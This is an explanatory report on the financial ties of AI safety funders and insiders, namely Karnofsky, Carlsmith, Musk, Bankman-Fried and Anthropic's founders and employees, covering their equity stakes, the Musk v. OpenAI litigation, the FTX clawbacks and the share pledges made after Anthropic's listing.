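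Karnofsky's point about impartiality is right but incomplete, because the amount of money involved affects how severe a conflict is. He had declined to reveal exactly how much equity his wife owned, saying readers didn't need the figure. Anthropic's amended prospectus has since shown that she held about 241.4 million ordinary shares as of 30 September 2026, including certain stock options. At the offer price of $83, they were worth about $20 billion. If she honours her pledge to give away 80%, the rest would still be worth about $4 billion. She planned to sell only about 3.3 million shares in the listing, or 1.4% of her holding, according to TechCrunch figures cited in Astera's *Сооснователи Anthropic планируют продать часть акций при выходе на биржу*.

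Karnofsky also told Scholl that he would pause AI development worldwide if the decision were his, and that almost everything he advocated would lower the value of the equity, if it had any effect. This is plausible for a pause but less clear for voluntary standards, which could help Anthropic if they led governments not to pass stricter laws. He didn't expect everyone to find his answer reassuring, and asked people to judge his arguments on their merits and decide for themselves how much weight to give his conflict of interest.

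### His job at Anthropic and his place on Coefficient's board

Karnofsky joined Anthropic in January 2025. The company didn't announce the hire, but a spokesperson confirmed it the following month, according to *Anthropic hired president Daniela Amodei's husband* (Mathews and Goldman, 2025). He was a member of technical staff and reported to Jared Kaplan, a co-founder. Less than two years after developing safety standards for the industry, he was helping to write Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for managing the risks of its most powerful models.

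Some websites still list Karnofsky as a director of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), but this is out of date. One is the *Coefficient Giving* page on Kris Yotam's wiki, a copy of a Wikipedia article. In April 2024 Karnofsky said he would stay on Open Philanthropy's board for the time being, but he was on neither of the two boards listed in a May 2025 copy of its *Governance* page. He is also absent from both boards on Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* page as of April 2026. That page doesn't list the directors of Coefficient's separate grantmaking entities, so it doesn't rule out a role at one of those.

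He therefore left the main boards between April 2024 and May 2025. He may have left before he started at Anthropic, or worked there for up to four months while still a director of a funder that supports groups evaluating the company. Moskovitz and Tuna sit on both boards.

### Joe Carlsmith's move

Joe Carlsmith, another senior member of staff, left Open Philanthropy for Anthropic in late 2025. He had worked at Open Philanthropy full-time since 2019 and had led the team that investigated its basic assumptions about AI, such as how soon powerful systems might arrive and how dangerous they could be. His job was research rather than choosing grantees, so his move is weaker evidence of possible bias in grants than Karnofsky's family ties are, but his team's conclusions helped to set the organisation's priorities.

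Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, wrote that he would help design the character of Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and the document describing how it should behave. He thought this might be the most useful thing he could do, and he wanted to see firsthand how a company handled problems he had been writing about from a distance. He believed Anthropic was probably good for the world on balance, but was less sure than he would have liked. He also accepted that Anthropic was already attracting too much of the field's talent and that his joining would add to the problem.

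Before accepting the job, he negotiated what he could publish. Anthropic has to approve what he writes about his work there. He can write freely about other subjects, including AI, if he makes clear that he speaks only for himself. He also agreed to keep Anthropic's communications staff informed. He recognised that social pressure could still make him hold back.

Carlsmith decided to accept Anthropic equity for now. A reader objected that someone evaluating Claude's character shouldn't stand to lose a fortune if he concluded that further training was unsafe. Carlsmith agreed that the conflict was real and could be large in decisions like whether Anthropic should drop out of the AI race. But he didn't want to turn down that much money casually. He could donate some of it, and he also cared about his own security, his family and the freedom to fund his own projects. He planned to arrange his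 finances so that he could comfortably leave Anthropic or see its shares lose value.

He also raised the possibility of paying safety staff in cash instead of shares of the same value. This would remove their direct stake in the share price, although they might still keep quiet to protect their salaries. If safety staff refused equity and got nothing in return, safety jobs would pay much less than jobs making models more capable, and some good researchers would choose the better-paid work. Another Anthropic employee replied that equity affected his judgement very little compared with his colleagues' opinions and his wish to keep a prestigious job. A reader pointed out that people often don't notice what influences them.

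Holly Elmore, who runs the campaign group PauseAI US, thinks nobody serious about safety should work at Anthropic. She called Carlsmith a "sellout" in an interview with Shapira, *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Carlsmith shares much of her alarm. He puts the chance that technology like Anthropic's destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, and thinks no private company should be able to impose that risk. They disagree about whether someone who believes this can do more good inside the company or outside it.

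## Elon Musk as AI risk donor, OpenAI co-founder and owner of xAI

Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, paid for most of an early round of academic grants in AI safety in 2015. Later that year he co-founded OpenAI as a nonprofit and became one of its main donors. In 2023 he founded xAI to compete with it. Unlike Tallinn and Moskovitz, who bought small stakes in companies that other people run, Musk runs his own AI company and has repeatedly sued OpenAI, its biggest rival.

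### DeepMind and the first safety grants

Musk, like Tallinn, invested early in DeepMind. Kahn's profile of Tallinn in Fortune (2020) traces both men's fear of superhuman AI to that experience, but gives no date or amount for Musk's investment. Google bought DeepMind in 2014, so Musk probably had no direct stake in it when he made his first big gift to AI safety.

That gift came in January 2015, when he promised $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, which Tallinn had co-founded the year before. *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (Siegel, 2015) reports that Musk said he agreed with leading AI researchers that safety was important. Most of the money would go to technical research and the rest to fields such as economics, law and ethics, according to the Cambridge existential risk research centre CSER (2015), which Musk advised.

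The institute announced the first grants that July, and Fortune (2015) reported that 37 research groups had received a share of $7 million. Most of the money came from Musk, according to Crowe's *Elon Musk Donates Millions to Protect Humans from Artificial Intelligence* (2015), and Open Philanthropy also contributed. The institute had planned to spend about $6 million of Musk's money in this round, according to GiveWell's *Future of Life Institute grant*, so Open Philanthropy's share was probably around $1 million.

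CSER and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute together received £1 million, according to the University of Oxford's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015). Some of Musk's money may therefore have gone to a centre he advised. This was a mild conflict of interest, since the Future of Life Institute ran the programme and Musk had no obvious way to profit from the grant through his advisory role.

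### What the institute says about Musk's money

The Musk Foundation gave the institute another $4 million in 2021, according to a tax filing described in *Elon Musk gave $5.7 billion to charity last year* (Alexander, 2022). Musk was still one of the institute's advisers when the article was written. The foundation held $9.4 billion and gave about $160 million to nonprofits that year, so the institute received about 2.5% of its giving. A children's hospital and a carbon removal prize each received more than ten times as much. AI safety was a much smaller part of Musk's philanthropy than of Tallinn's.

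It isn't clear whether the $4 million was a new gift or part of the original $10 million. Galef (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*, announced the $10 million on the institute's behalf as a pledge, and donors often pay pledges in instalments. Musk's known support for the institute is therefore between $10 million and $14 million.

The Future of Life Institute plays down Musk's importance as a donor. Its *Finances* page credits him with seed funding for the first academic grant programme in AI safety but doesn't mention the 2021 gift. The page lists the cryptocurrency programmer Vitalik Buterin as the largest donor "by far". The institute says there that no donor influences its positions except Tallinn, one of its five directors. When the institute called for a pause in AI training in 2023, Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* first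 described the Musk Foundation as the institute's primary donor, then corrected this to "a major" donor.

The Future of Life Institute spent $46.2 million in 2025, so Musk's known donations to it would have covered less than four months of that year's costs. It has also paid its costs mainly from its endowment. An earlier version of its *Finances* page listed only $85,000 in 2024 income from individual and new donors. This makes a large personal gift from Musk in 2024 unlikely, though the category might not include a foundation that had given before.

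The institute refuses donations from companies trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can match people at almost any task. Unlike the earlier version, the current page names Anthropic and "Elon Musk's SpaceXAI" as examples. But the stated rule covers companies and not their owners, so it doesn't clearly rule out donations from Musk himself, his foundation or an Anthropic founder.

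### What he promised OpenAI and what he gave

OpenAI launched in December 2015 with a $1 billion commitment from Musk, Sam Altman, Peter Thiel and several other people and companies, though press accounts sometimes attribute the whole sum to Musk. Musk told his co-founders to announce a $1 billion commitment (OpenAI, 2024). He also promised in an email to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide, according to *OpenAI reveals emails showing Elon Musk backed its plans* (Metz and Ghaffary, 2024).

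Musk gave OpenAI about $38 million in total, according to *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (OPB, 2026), an Associated Press story, and *OpenAI, Microsoft Must Face Musk Fraud Fight In April Trial* (Atkins, 2026). *OpenAI Can't Ax Musk's Fraud Claim Over For-Profit Plan* (Eslinger, 2026) puts the total at $45 million, and OpenAI has said it was less than that. Musk testified that he gave $5 million a quarter and also paid $3 million a year in rent, as Adi Robertson reported from the courtroom. Different ways of counting the rent might explain some of the discrepancy, but none of these accounts resolves it.

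Musk gave OpenAI's nonprofit $38 million, less than a third of its donations, while other donors gave more than $90 million. His contribution was 3.8% of the sum announced at the launch. The group had made that commitment together, and OpenAI had said it would need only a tiny fraction of the money in its first few years, so the low percentage doesn't prove that he broke his word. In May 2023 he told CNBC "I am the reason OpenAI exists", according to Fortune (2024). That may fairly describe his role as a founder, but it overstates his share of the funding.

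### The argument over control

By 2017 OpenAI's founders thought they would need more money than donors would give, and they discussed setting up a for-profit company. OpenAI says that Musk demanded a majority of the shares, absolute control and the job of chief executive. That September he registered Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies as a public benefit corporation, which is a for-profit company with a stated social purpose. The other founders rejected his terms because they didn't want one person to control the technology.

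OpenAI published this account while Musk was suing it, but his testimony supports part of the account. Bloomberg's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI* reports that the founders considered giving him a majority stake and the right to fill four of 12 board seats, with one seat each for Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever. Musk told the jury that he had meant his majority to shrink quickly as other investors came in.

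OpenAI says Musk warned in January 2018 that it was on a path to certain failure unless it merged with Tesla, which was developing AI for self-driving cars. He stepped down as co-chair the following month. Fox Business' *Federal jury delivers verdict on Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI* links his departure to his failure to win over OpenAI's other leaders.

The disagreement matters because Musk later based a lawsuit on OpenAI's promise to remain a nonprofit. OpenAI has published notes of a September 2017 call in which he talked about moving from a nonprofit to "essentially philanthropic endeavor and is B-corp or C-corp or something". So he was willing to consider a for-profit company, at least one with a charitable purpose. But Brockman's private notes from the same year look bad for OpenAI. He wrote that if they were "doing b-corp" three months later "then it was a lie", as quoted in Bloomberg's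 *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*. Musk testified that he donated more than $10 million after OpenAI's leaders had assured him that it would remain a nonprofit.

### A call for a pause and a new AI company

In March 2023 Musk signed the Future of Life Institute's open letter calling for a six-month pause in training models more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. He was one of more than 1,100 early signatories, according to *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (Kahn, 2023). OpenAI's timeline dates the start of xAI to the same month.

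That coincidence led people to suspect that Musk had used the institute to slow down a competitor. The institute denies that he helped write the letter. According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), its staff drafted the letter in consultation with AI experts and several nonprofit heads, and the other signatories learned of it only when asked to sign. The institute had been worried about AI for years before xAI existed, and Buterin's money had already made it much less dependent on Musk. Musk's signature brought the letter publicity, but there is no good evidence that he was behind it.

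Musk had a clearer interest in a pause. The letter applied to the handful of companies that could train something beyond GPT-4, and xAI was not yet one of them. A pause would not have hurt Musk, and it would have given his new company time to hire people and buy chips. Tallinn, as an investor in Anthropic, had something to lose.

Since SpaceX bought xAI in early 2026, Musk has held his xAI stake through SpaceX. xAI's name has changed more than once. The Future of Life Institute calls it SpaceXAI. According to Infobae's *Un juez fijó para marzo el juicio de las empresas de Musk* (2026), a Texas judge let it appear in a lawsuit as SpaceX Super Intelligence in November 2026.

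### Musk v. OpenAI

Musk first sued OpenAI in early 2024. He argued that its leaders had accepted his donations on the understanding that it would remain a nonprofit working for the public, and had then enriched themselves by turning it into a business. *OpenAI's Corporate Structure Questioned in Musk Lawsuit*, which appears to contain the text of his complaint, quotes emails from the founding period, including one in which Altman sent Musk a draft announcement describing OpenAI as "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return".

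The main legal question was whether these gifts had created a charitable trust, which would oblige OpenAI to use the money for a particular purpose. In March 2025 Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused to block OpenAI's conversion to a for-profit company before a trial, because Musk hadn't shown that he was likely to win, according to Fortune (2025). But she indicated that she would probably side with him if his donations had created a trust. Geeta Kohli Tewari, a law professor, told Fortune (2025) that a donor without a binding contract can't control whether a nonprofit converts.

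Musk acknowledged at the trial that he had no such contract for his early donation to OpenAI, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Says No Contract Dictating His Early Donation to OpenAI* (2026). He said he had relied on OpenAI's founding mission and corporate charter, and told the court, "If you make a nonprofit, it's a nonprofit."

While suing OpenAI, Musk also tried to buy it. In February 2025 he led a group of investors who offered $97.4 billion for the assets controlled by its nonprofit, and OpenAI's board rejected the offer. OpenAI was then trying to free its business from the nonprofit's control, and a high outside offer made it harder to pay the nonprofit a low price for giving up that control. The bid could therefore have helped the nonprofit, but it could also have made the conversion more expensive for xAI's main competitor.

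OpenAI called the bid a sham. It described Musk as "a frustrated commercial competitor seeking to slow down a mission-driven market leader", according to New India Abroad. Its lawyers made a similar argument throughout the trial, according to The Next Web's *Musk loses OpenAI lawsuit*. Musk denied this. OpenAI also used the case to subpoena at least seven nonprofits that had criticised it, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025).

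The judge sent the case to trial in January 2026. She found enough evidence for a jury to consider whether Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, had knowingly helped OpenAI break its obligations to donors. She threw out a separate claim that Microsoft had unjustly enriched itself at Musk's expense.

The trial opened in Oakland in late April and ended on 18 May. After deliberating for less than two hours, all nine jurors agreed that Musk had sued too late. The jury's role was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted its verdict at once and dismissed the claims. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding, according to Fortune (2026).

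Nobody has therefore ruled on whether OpenAI betrayed its donors. Mondaq's *AI世纪诉讼未完待续* explains that jurors were instructed on the verdict form to skip that question if they found that the deadline had passed. Both sides have reason to exaggerate the result, but OpenAI won without having to show that it had kept its promises, and no court found Musk's complaint baseless.

Musk called the verdict a "terrible precedent" and vowed to appeal, according to PBS. He would normally have had to wait until the rest of the case was finished, so on 19 May he asked the judge to enter a separate final judgment on the claims he had lost, which would let him appeal immediately. According to Mondaq's update, which covers events up to August, the judge had not granted the request and Musk had not filed a notice of appeal.

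The unfinished part of the case is about competition. Musk and xAI accuse OpenAI and Microsoft of discouraging investors from funding rivals and of making exclusive deals for technology and computing power. Gonzalez Rogers has expressed doubt about these claims, given the "fierce competition" in AI. OpenAI has countersued for unfair competition and interference with its business prospects, which Musk and xAI deny. In July the judge appointed a mediator to try to settle the whole dispute.

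### xAI's own lawsuits

Two other cases have little to do with OpenAI's charitable mission. In one, xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets through a former xAI engineer. A San Francisco judge dismissed the case in June 2026 because xAI hadn't shown that OpenAI induced him to take anything, according to the South China Morning Post's *US judge dismisses Musk’s xAI trade secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). She later refused to make xAI pay $1 million of OpenAI's legal fees because the claims, though unsuccessful, weren't "objectively specious", according to Konnath's *OpenAI Loses $1M Fee Award After Defeating SpaceXAI Suit* (2026).

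In the other case, xAI and Musk's social network X sued Apple and OpenAI in Texas in August 2025. They claim that Apple's deal to build ChatGPT into the iPhone shut out rivals such as xAI's chatbot, Grok. Apple settled on confidential terms and left the case in September 2026. OpenAI says the deal isn't exclusive and has asked the judge to rule in its favour without a trial. If he refuses, a jury will hear the case from 15 March 2027.

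### Concern or rivalry

Musk's defenders believe that he fears dangerous AI and has opposed OpenAI because it abandoned its mission. OpenAI's lawyers say he wants to hold back a competitor. Each explanation fits some of his actions better than others.

Sincere concern explains Musk's 2015 gift better than rivalry does. He didn't yet run a company that trained general AI models, and the money went to dozens of outside research teams whose work he would not own.

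The events of 2017 and 2018 are harder to interpret. Someone who feared AI might well want to control the most promising lab because he trusted himself more than anyone else. But merging OpenAI with Tesla would have put it inside an ordinary company with shareholders. That weakens Musk's later claim that OpenAI's nonprofit status was essential, though it is only weak evidence about whether he feared AI.

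Musk's signature on the pause letter doesn't show whether he was motivated by concern about AI risk or by xAI's commercial interests, since a worried donor and the owner of a young competitor would both have signed it. Support for a pause that set xAI back more than its rivals would have been much better evidence of concern.

The lawsuits suggest rivalry more than disappointment. A disappointed donor could have brought the claim about the charitable trust, but he would not have needed to add xAI's complaints about investors, computing power and smartphone deals. Musk also brought the donor claim only after ChatGPT had succeeded and he had founded a competitor, and OpenAI's other founders say he had known about their plans all along. Still, any company may defend its trade secrets, whatever its owner believes about AI risk.

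xAI's own conduct offers a better test, because Musk has far more control over it than over OpenAI. If concern about safety guided his business decisions, xAI should be at least as careful as its competitors. But it came last in SaferAI's ratings of risk management. It also released Grok 4 in July 2025 without the safety report that OpenAI and Anthropic usually publish with a major model, and only published one the following month.

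xAI's size is a partial excuse. Musk testified that it had a few hundred employees, compared with several thousand at OpenAI, so it probably couldn't afford as large a safety team. But a company that can train a frontier model can afford to write up its safety tests before releasing it. The SaferAI ratings are weaker evidence, since they cover only one round.

Musk was probably sincere about AI risk in 2015, and may still be. But his concern hasn't made xAI unusually careful, and since 2023 his warnings about OpenAI have also served his financial interests. His statements about OpenAI therefore deserve the same caution as any competitor's, even when he turns out to be right. That caution doesn't automatically extend to everyone he once funded. The Future of Life Institute gave xAI a D in its 2025 safety grades, which suggests that his early donations didn't buy its loyalty.

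## Sam Bankman-Fried's Anthropic stake and the FTX Future Fund

Sam Bankman-Fried founded FTX, once one of the world's largest cryptocurrency exchanges, and owned 90% of the trading firm Alameda Research. In 2022 the two companies were Anthropic's biggest source of money, while a new fund in his charitable foundation made grants to AI safety groups. FTX went bankrupt that November. Some of the fund's grantees lost money they had been counting on, and the Anthropic shares went towards repaying FTX's customers.

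### The investment in Anthropic

FTX and Alameda paid about $500 million for 13.56% of Anthropic, according to Minfin's *FTX продала акції Anthropic за $1,34 млрд* (2026). Many reports date the purchase to 2021, but the share price suggests it was part of the Series B round, which closed on 28 April 2022. iProUP's *FTX vendió su participación en Anthropic para pagar deudas* reports that FTX held 44.54 million Series B shares, and Notice's *Anthropic Report* (2024) lists that round's price as $11.2261 a share. At that price, the shares would have cost almost exactly $500 million. FTX could still have agreed to the deal months before the round closed.

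Other reports, including CoinDesk's *FTX to Sell $884M of Anthropic Shares to Two Dozen Institutional Investors* (2024), say that the $500 million bought 8% of the company. That is probably the size of the stake in 2024, after later funding rounds had diluted it. Paying $500 million for 8% would have valued Anthropic at $6.25 billion, but the Financial Times puts its value at the time at about $4 billion, according to Dagens PS's *Bedragaren satsade kundernas pengar på Anthropic. Förlorade 372 miljarder*.

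Bankman-Fried's companies FTX and Alameda supplied 86% of the $580 million Series B and 71% of the Series A and Series B combined, based on the totals in CNA's *Anthropic's path from AI startup to industry-defining IPO*. Tallinn led the Series A.

Tallinn has written that FTX's shares in Anthropic carried no votes, so Bankman-Fried couldn't use them to elect directors. He might still have had some informal influence, as the largest investor in a young company usually does.

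Bankman-Fried says he invested in Anthropic partly for ideological reasons. In an October 2026 interview with The Economist, republished by Hindustan Times as *Sam Bankman-Fried says he has paid his debts*, he said the company "took seriously the duty to have a positive impact with their business". His account is believable because many of Anthropic's founders shared his commitment to effective altruism. But he gave the interview from prison while seeking a pardon, and had good reason to present his old investments as public-spirited.

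### The Future Fund

The FTX Foundation, which got most of its money from Bankman-Fried, launched the Future Fund on 28 February 2022. The fund's *Announcing the Future Fund* (2022) set out a plan to distribute at least $100 million that year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Even the lower figure would have made it a major funder, given that Open Philanthropy spent $168 million on AI safety in 2024.

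The fund supported anything it thought would improve humanity's long-term prospects, including work on preventing pandemics, so only part of the $100 million was for AI. The figure was also a target set at launch, so it doesn't show how much grantees had received by the time FTX failed. The sums still give some idea of Bankman-Fried's priorities, since his companies had put five times as much into Anthropic as his fund promised, at a minimum, to all its causes in its first year.

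Nick Beckstead ran the fund with a team of three, according to its launch post. The team included Will MacAskill, a philosopher who helped start effective altruism. The first open call for applications closed after three weeks. The fund also tried regranting, in which it gave outside people budgets and let them recommend grants. In a June 2022 update, the fund described its main aim for the year as "bold and decisive tests of new funding models" and published lists of its public grants and regrants.

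Regranting reduced Bankman-Fried's direct involvement in individual grants, much as outside recommenders reduce Tallinn's at the Survival and Flourishing Fund. It did not spread the financial risk, because all the regrantors drew on the same fortune.

### Unpaid grants and clawbacks

FTX collapsed less than nine months after the fund's launch. When customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, $8 billion was missing from their accounts, according to Head Topics' *Sam Bankman-Fried Missed $35 Billion Anthropic Windfall After FTX Sold Stake*. A year later a jury convicted Bankman-Fried on seven counts of fraud and conspiracy. He had spent the missing money on luxury property, political donations and investments in startups, including Anthropic. None of these sources alleges that Anthropic knew where the money came from.

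Transformer reports that after the collapse, some grantees had planned around promised grants that the fund could no longer pay, while others faced having to return money they had already received, known as a clawback. It doesn't say how many groups were affected or how much they returned.

When a company goes bankrupt, American law lets its estate (the legal body that gathers its assets for creditors) claw back some earlier payments, generally reaching back at least two years. Payments are most exposed if the company was insolvent and got nothing of similar value in return. Grants fit that description well because they are gifts, and the Future Fund made all of its grants within two years of FTX's bankruptcy. A research group that received $300,000 in May 2022 and spent it on salaries could therefore get a demand for money it no longer had, even if it had done nothing wrong.

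Anthropic was in a much safer position than the charities Bankman-Fried had funded. It had probably taken far more of his money than any of them, but it had issued shares in return, which the FTX estate could sell.

Open Philanthropy helped some of the affected groups. Bastian Stern's *Open Phil is seeking applications from grantees impacted by recent events* invited applications from organisations that had lost Future Fund money. This help was useful, but it also meant that safety groups were turning from one Anthropic investor to another. Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main funder, personally owned Anthropic shares until early 2025.

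The shortage reached groups that had never applied to FTX. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants to people and small projects working on extreme risks, raised its standard for grants at the end of 2022 because less money was available for such work. It calculated that the new standard would have ruled out 28% of the grants it had made earlier in the year. By July 2023 it had about $993,000 in reserve and was spending around $1 million a month. FTX was probably not the only cause, since Facebook's parent company, the source of Moskovitz's fortune, also fell sharply in value in 2022.

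At the same time, the Long-Term Future Fund was trying to rely less on Open Philanthropy, which had provided about 45% of its 2022 funding. The collapse of the FTX Future Fund, another large donor, made this much harder. To help, Open Philanthropy agreed to give $2 for every $1 from small donors over six months, up to $3.5 million.

### How the estate sold the shares

The FTX estate first tried to sell its Anthropic shares in June 2023, but the attempt failed after months of checks by potential buyers. By early 2024, its stake had fallen to about 7.8% of the company. That February, a Delaware bankruptcy court allowed a sale after FTX compromised with a group of customers who had objected, according to the American Bankruptcy Institute.

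The estate sold the shares in two parts. In March it agreed to sell about 29.5 million of them, two-thirds of the holding, to 24 buyers for $884 million. The largest buyer, ATIC Third International Investment Company, paid $500 million. It belongs to Mubadala, Abu Dhabi's sovereign wealth fund. Jane Street, the trading firm where Bankman-Fried once worked, paid $100 million, according to The Block's *FTX to sell two-thirds of Anthropic stake for $884 million*. The Ford Foundation and funds managed by Fidelity also bought shares.

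The original stake in Anthropic belonged to Bankman-Fried's companies, not to his foundation. Any profit would have gone to the companies' owners, mainly Bankman-Fried himself, and he would then have decided how much to give away.

The estate sold the remaining 15 million shares a couple of months later for just over $452 million. G Squared, a venture capital firm, was the biggest buyer, taking 4.5 million shares for about $135 million, according to crypto.news' *FTX sells remaining Anthropic shares for $452m*. The two sales together raised about $1.336 billion. Mathews and Goldman give $884 million as the price of the whole stake, but that covers only the first sale.

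The estate doesn't seem to have sold at a discount to what other investors were paying Anthropic itself. ATIC paid $500 million for 16,664,167 shares, or $30.0045 each. Notice lists exactly that price for most of the shares in Anthropic's Series D, the funding round of the same period.

In October 2024 a court approved a plan to pay FTX's creditors between $14.7 billion and $16.5 billion. The proceeds from the Anthropic sales equaled 8% or 9% of that. Most customers were due at least 118% of their claims, which the plan valued in dollars at November 2022 prices. Someone who had kept bitcoin at FTX got back its value on the day of the bankruptcy, plus interest, and missed the later rise in price. By March 2026 most customers had received all or nearly all of what the plan allowed them, according to Dagens PS.

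### What the shares would be worth now

The estate received $836 million more than FTX and Alameda had paid, a gain of 167% in about two years, though later buyers did much better.

The number of shares is a better basis than the percentage for valuing the same holding at Anthropic's listing. In September 2026, Anthropic split each share into ten, which turned 44.54 million shares into 445.4 million. WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026) gives the offer price as $83, so the holding would have been worth about $37 billion.

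| Date | Price per share before the split | Value of the holding |
|---|---|---|
| Purchase, Series B | $11.23 | $500M |
| Sales by the estate, 2024 | about $30 | $1.34B |
| Offer price, November 2026 | $830 | $37.0B |
| Close on the first day of trading | $971.70 | $43.3B |

At the offer price, the shares were worth about 28 times what the estate sold them for and 74 times what Bankman-Fried's companies paid.

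This calculation already allows for dilution, which reduces a holder's percentage of the company but not the number of shares. Minfin reports a similar calculation by the news site Decrypt but mistakenly warns that it leaves out later dilution. The warning would apply to an estimate based on a fixed percentage, such as The Economist's suggestion that an 8% stake might be worth $160 billion, because the holding would have fallen to about 2.5% of Anthropic by the time of the listing.

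The $37 billion figure is rough because it assumes that each Series B share would have become one ordinary share before the split. It also ignores tax, restrictions on when early investors can sell, and the effect of so large a sale on the price. The 445 million shares are nearly half as many as Anthropic sold in the listing, so anyone trying to sell them all at once would probably have had to accept less than $83 a share. The estate could hardly have kept its creditors waiting until 2026 on the chance that Anthropic would do this well, although its decision shows how expensive an early sale can be.

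Bankman-Fried uses the shares' rise in his defence, arguing that FTX could have repaid everyone if he had been given more time. In September 2026 he cited the Anthropic investment in an appeal to the Supreme Court. An appeals court had rejected this reasoning in June, ruling that the fraud took place as soon as he moved customers' money to Alameda, even if he sincerely expected to return it. The trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, compared him to a thief who takes stolen money to Las Vegas and wins.

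### Whether the stake influenced grantees

No public evidence shows that Bankman-Fried's stake changed what Future Fund grantees said about Anthropic. This doesn't rule out influence, because there is very little opportunity to detect it in this case.

The fund and the Series B stake coexisted for only about six and a half months, from the end of April to November 2022. Anthropic didn't release Claude until March 2023, so grantees had no public product to test and much less reason to discuss the company than they would today. A comparison between Future Fund grantees and similar groups without FTX money would therefore have few statements about Anthropic to examine. The fund could also have influenced the debate without changing anyone's mind, by choosing grantees who already liked Anthropic.

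After FTX's bankruptcy, grantees no longer had a financial reason to please Bankman-Fried. The estate owned the Anthropic shares until 2024, but it was trying to recover past grants rather than make new ones.

The harm to grantees that Transformer describes came from the donor's insolvency and fraud. Rules about conflicts of interest with AI companies would have done little to prevent it. A policy of refusing money from AI companies and their executives, like METR's, wouldn't have excluded Bankman-Fried, who ran a cryptocurrency exchange. A stricter rule against taking money from Anthropic investors would have protected grantees only from the spring of 2022, and for a reason unrelated to the insolvency or fraud.

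Grantees could have limited the damage by raising money from several unrelated donors, keeping larger reserves and not hiring based on grants they hadn't yet received. None of that is easy for a small organisation when one donor offers to pay for everything. Detecting the fraud would have been even harder, since professional investors and FTX's own customers also missed it.

Donations from Anthropic's staff should carry less of this risk. Jeff Kaufman, who works on biosecurity and has written about the expected wave of giving, told Transformer that nobody would claw back gifts of legitimately earned shares, even if the whole AI industry collapsed. But that applies to money a group has already received, and a promised gift of Anthropic shares could still shrink or never arrive if the price fell first.

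## Anthropic's founders and employees, and the company foundations, as new donors

Anthropic's listing on 19 November 2026 put a market price on stock that its owners have promised to charity or the public good. The company's seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. About half of the employees have pledged some of theirs, and Anthropic adds matching shares. The company has also put 5% of its stock into a new Public Benefit Fund. At the closing price on 3 December, these shares were worth about $360 billion, nearly 200 times the AI safety funding that Manifund's table lists for 2026. Very little of the money has moved yet, and most of it may well go to causes other than AI safety.

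### The founders' pledges

Each co-founder owned between 241 and 245 million shares at the end of September 2026, according to the prospectus figures in Financial Express. Together they owned 1.70 billion. They sold a little over 23 million in the listing, according to KBBI's *AI giant Anthropic raises more than $100 billion in record-setting IPO* (2026), which left about 1.68 billion. The 80 percent they pledged comes to 1.34 billion shares, worth about $111 billion at the offer price of $83. This is close to the Associated Press estimate of $112 billion. In March, when private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer estimated that the same pledges were worth $37.8 billion.

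Nobody can enforce these pledges. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) reports that Anthropic calls them "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent in its prospectus. The founders haven't settled when they will give, how much or to whom, and each can decide separately.

US rules require directors and senior executives of a listed company to report gifts of its shares within days, so outsiders should learn when Dario or Daniela Amodei gives away stock. But the report doesn't have to name the charity, and if the shares go first to a foundation or a donor-advised fund, it won't show where the money ends up. Founders who are neither directors nor senior executives don't have to file one.

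Large gifts will have to wait because the founders agreed to a lock-up, a period after a listing during which existing shareholders may not sell. It lasts up to 365 days from 18 November 2026, but could end sooner, after Anthropic reports its results for the third quarter of 2027. Some of the founders' shares may become available to sell after about 180 days.

The shares they sold in the listing brought in about $1.9 billion before tax, and the lock-up doesn't stop them from giving that money away. KSL reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at least one co-founder plans to donate to Trump Accounts, a US savings programme for children.

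### Employees' gifts and the company match

Anthropic matches share pledges 3-to-1 for longer-serving employees and 1-to-1 for newer ones. If a longer-serving employee gives 1,000 shares, the company adds 3,000, and the employee can direct the value of all 4,000 to a cause of their choice. If the employee drops the pledge, a charity may lose the value of all 4,000.

Anthropic makes its matching donations in Class N shares, which have the same economic value as ordinary shares but generally no vote. According to the prospectus Anthropic filed in October, they generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unrelated buyer. A charity can therefore sell the matching shares to raise money but generally can't use them to influence the company.

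*Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, votes the Anthropic shares owned by two charities. This adds little to his power, since he and the other founders already control 50.1% of the general shareholder vote. But a donor who gives shares under such an arrangement gives the charity their financial value without the voting power.

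Many employees will probably use donor-advised funds. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy. An employee who puts shares into an account can usually claim the tax deduction immediately and choose the final recipients later. The law sets no minimum annual payout, so the shares could stay in the account for years while the donor decides.

These accounts also make the donors hard to trace. The organisation that runs the accounts publishes a list of its grants, but doesn't have to reveal which account holder recommended each one. American public charities generally don't have to publish their donors' names either. Unlike directors, rank-and-file employees don't have to report their gifts. An AI evaluator could therefore receive millions of dollars from an Anthropic employee without the public finding out, unless one of them chose to disclose it.

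Most employees face a lock-up of up to 180 days. It would end on 17 May 2027 at the latest, but could end earlier, after Anthropic reports its first-quarter results. Many employees also can't give away most of their shares until it ends, so the first large wave of donations is likely in spring 2027.

### What the shares are worth

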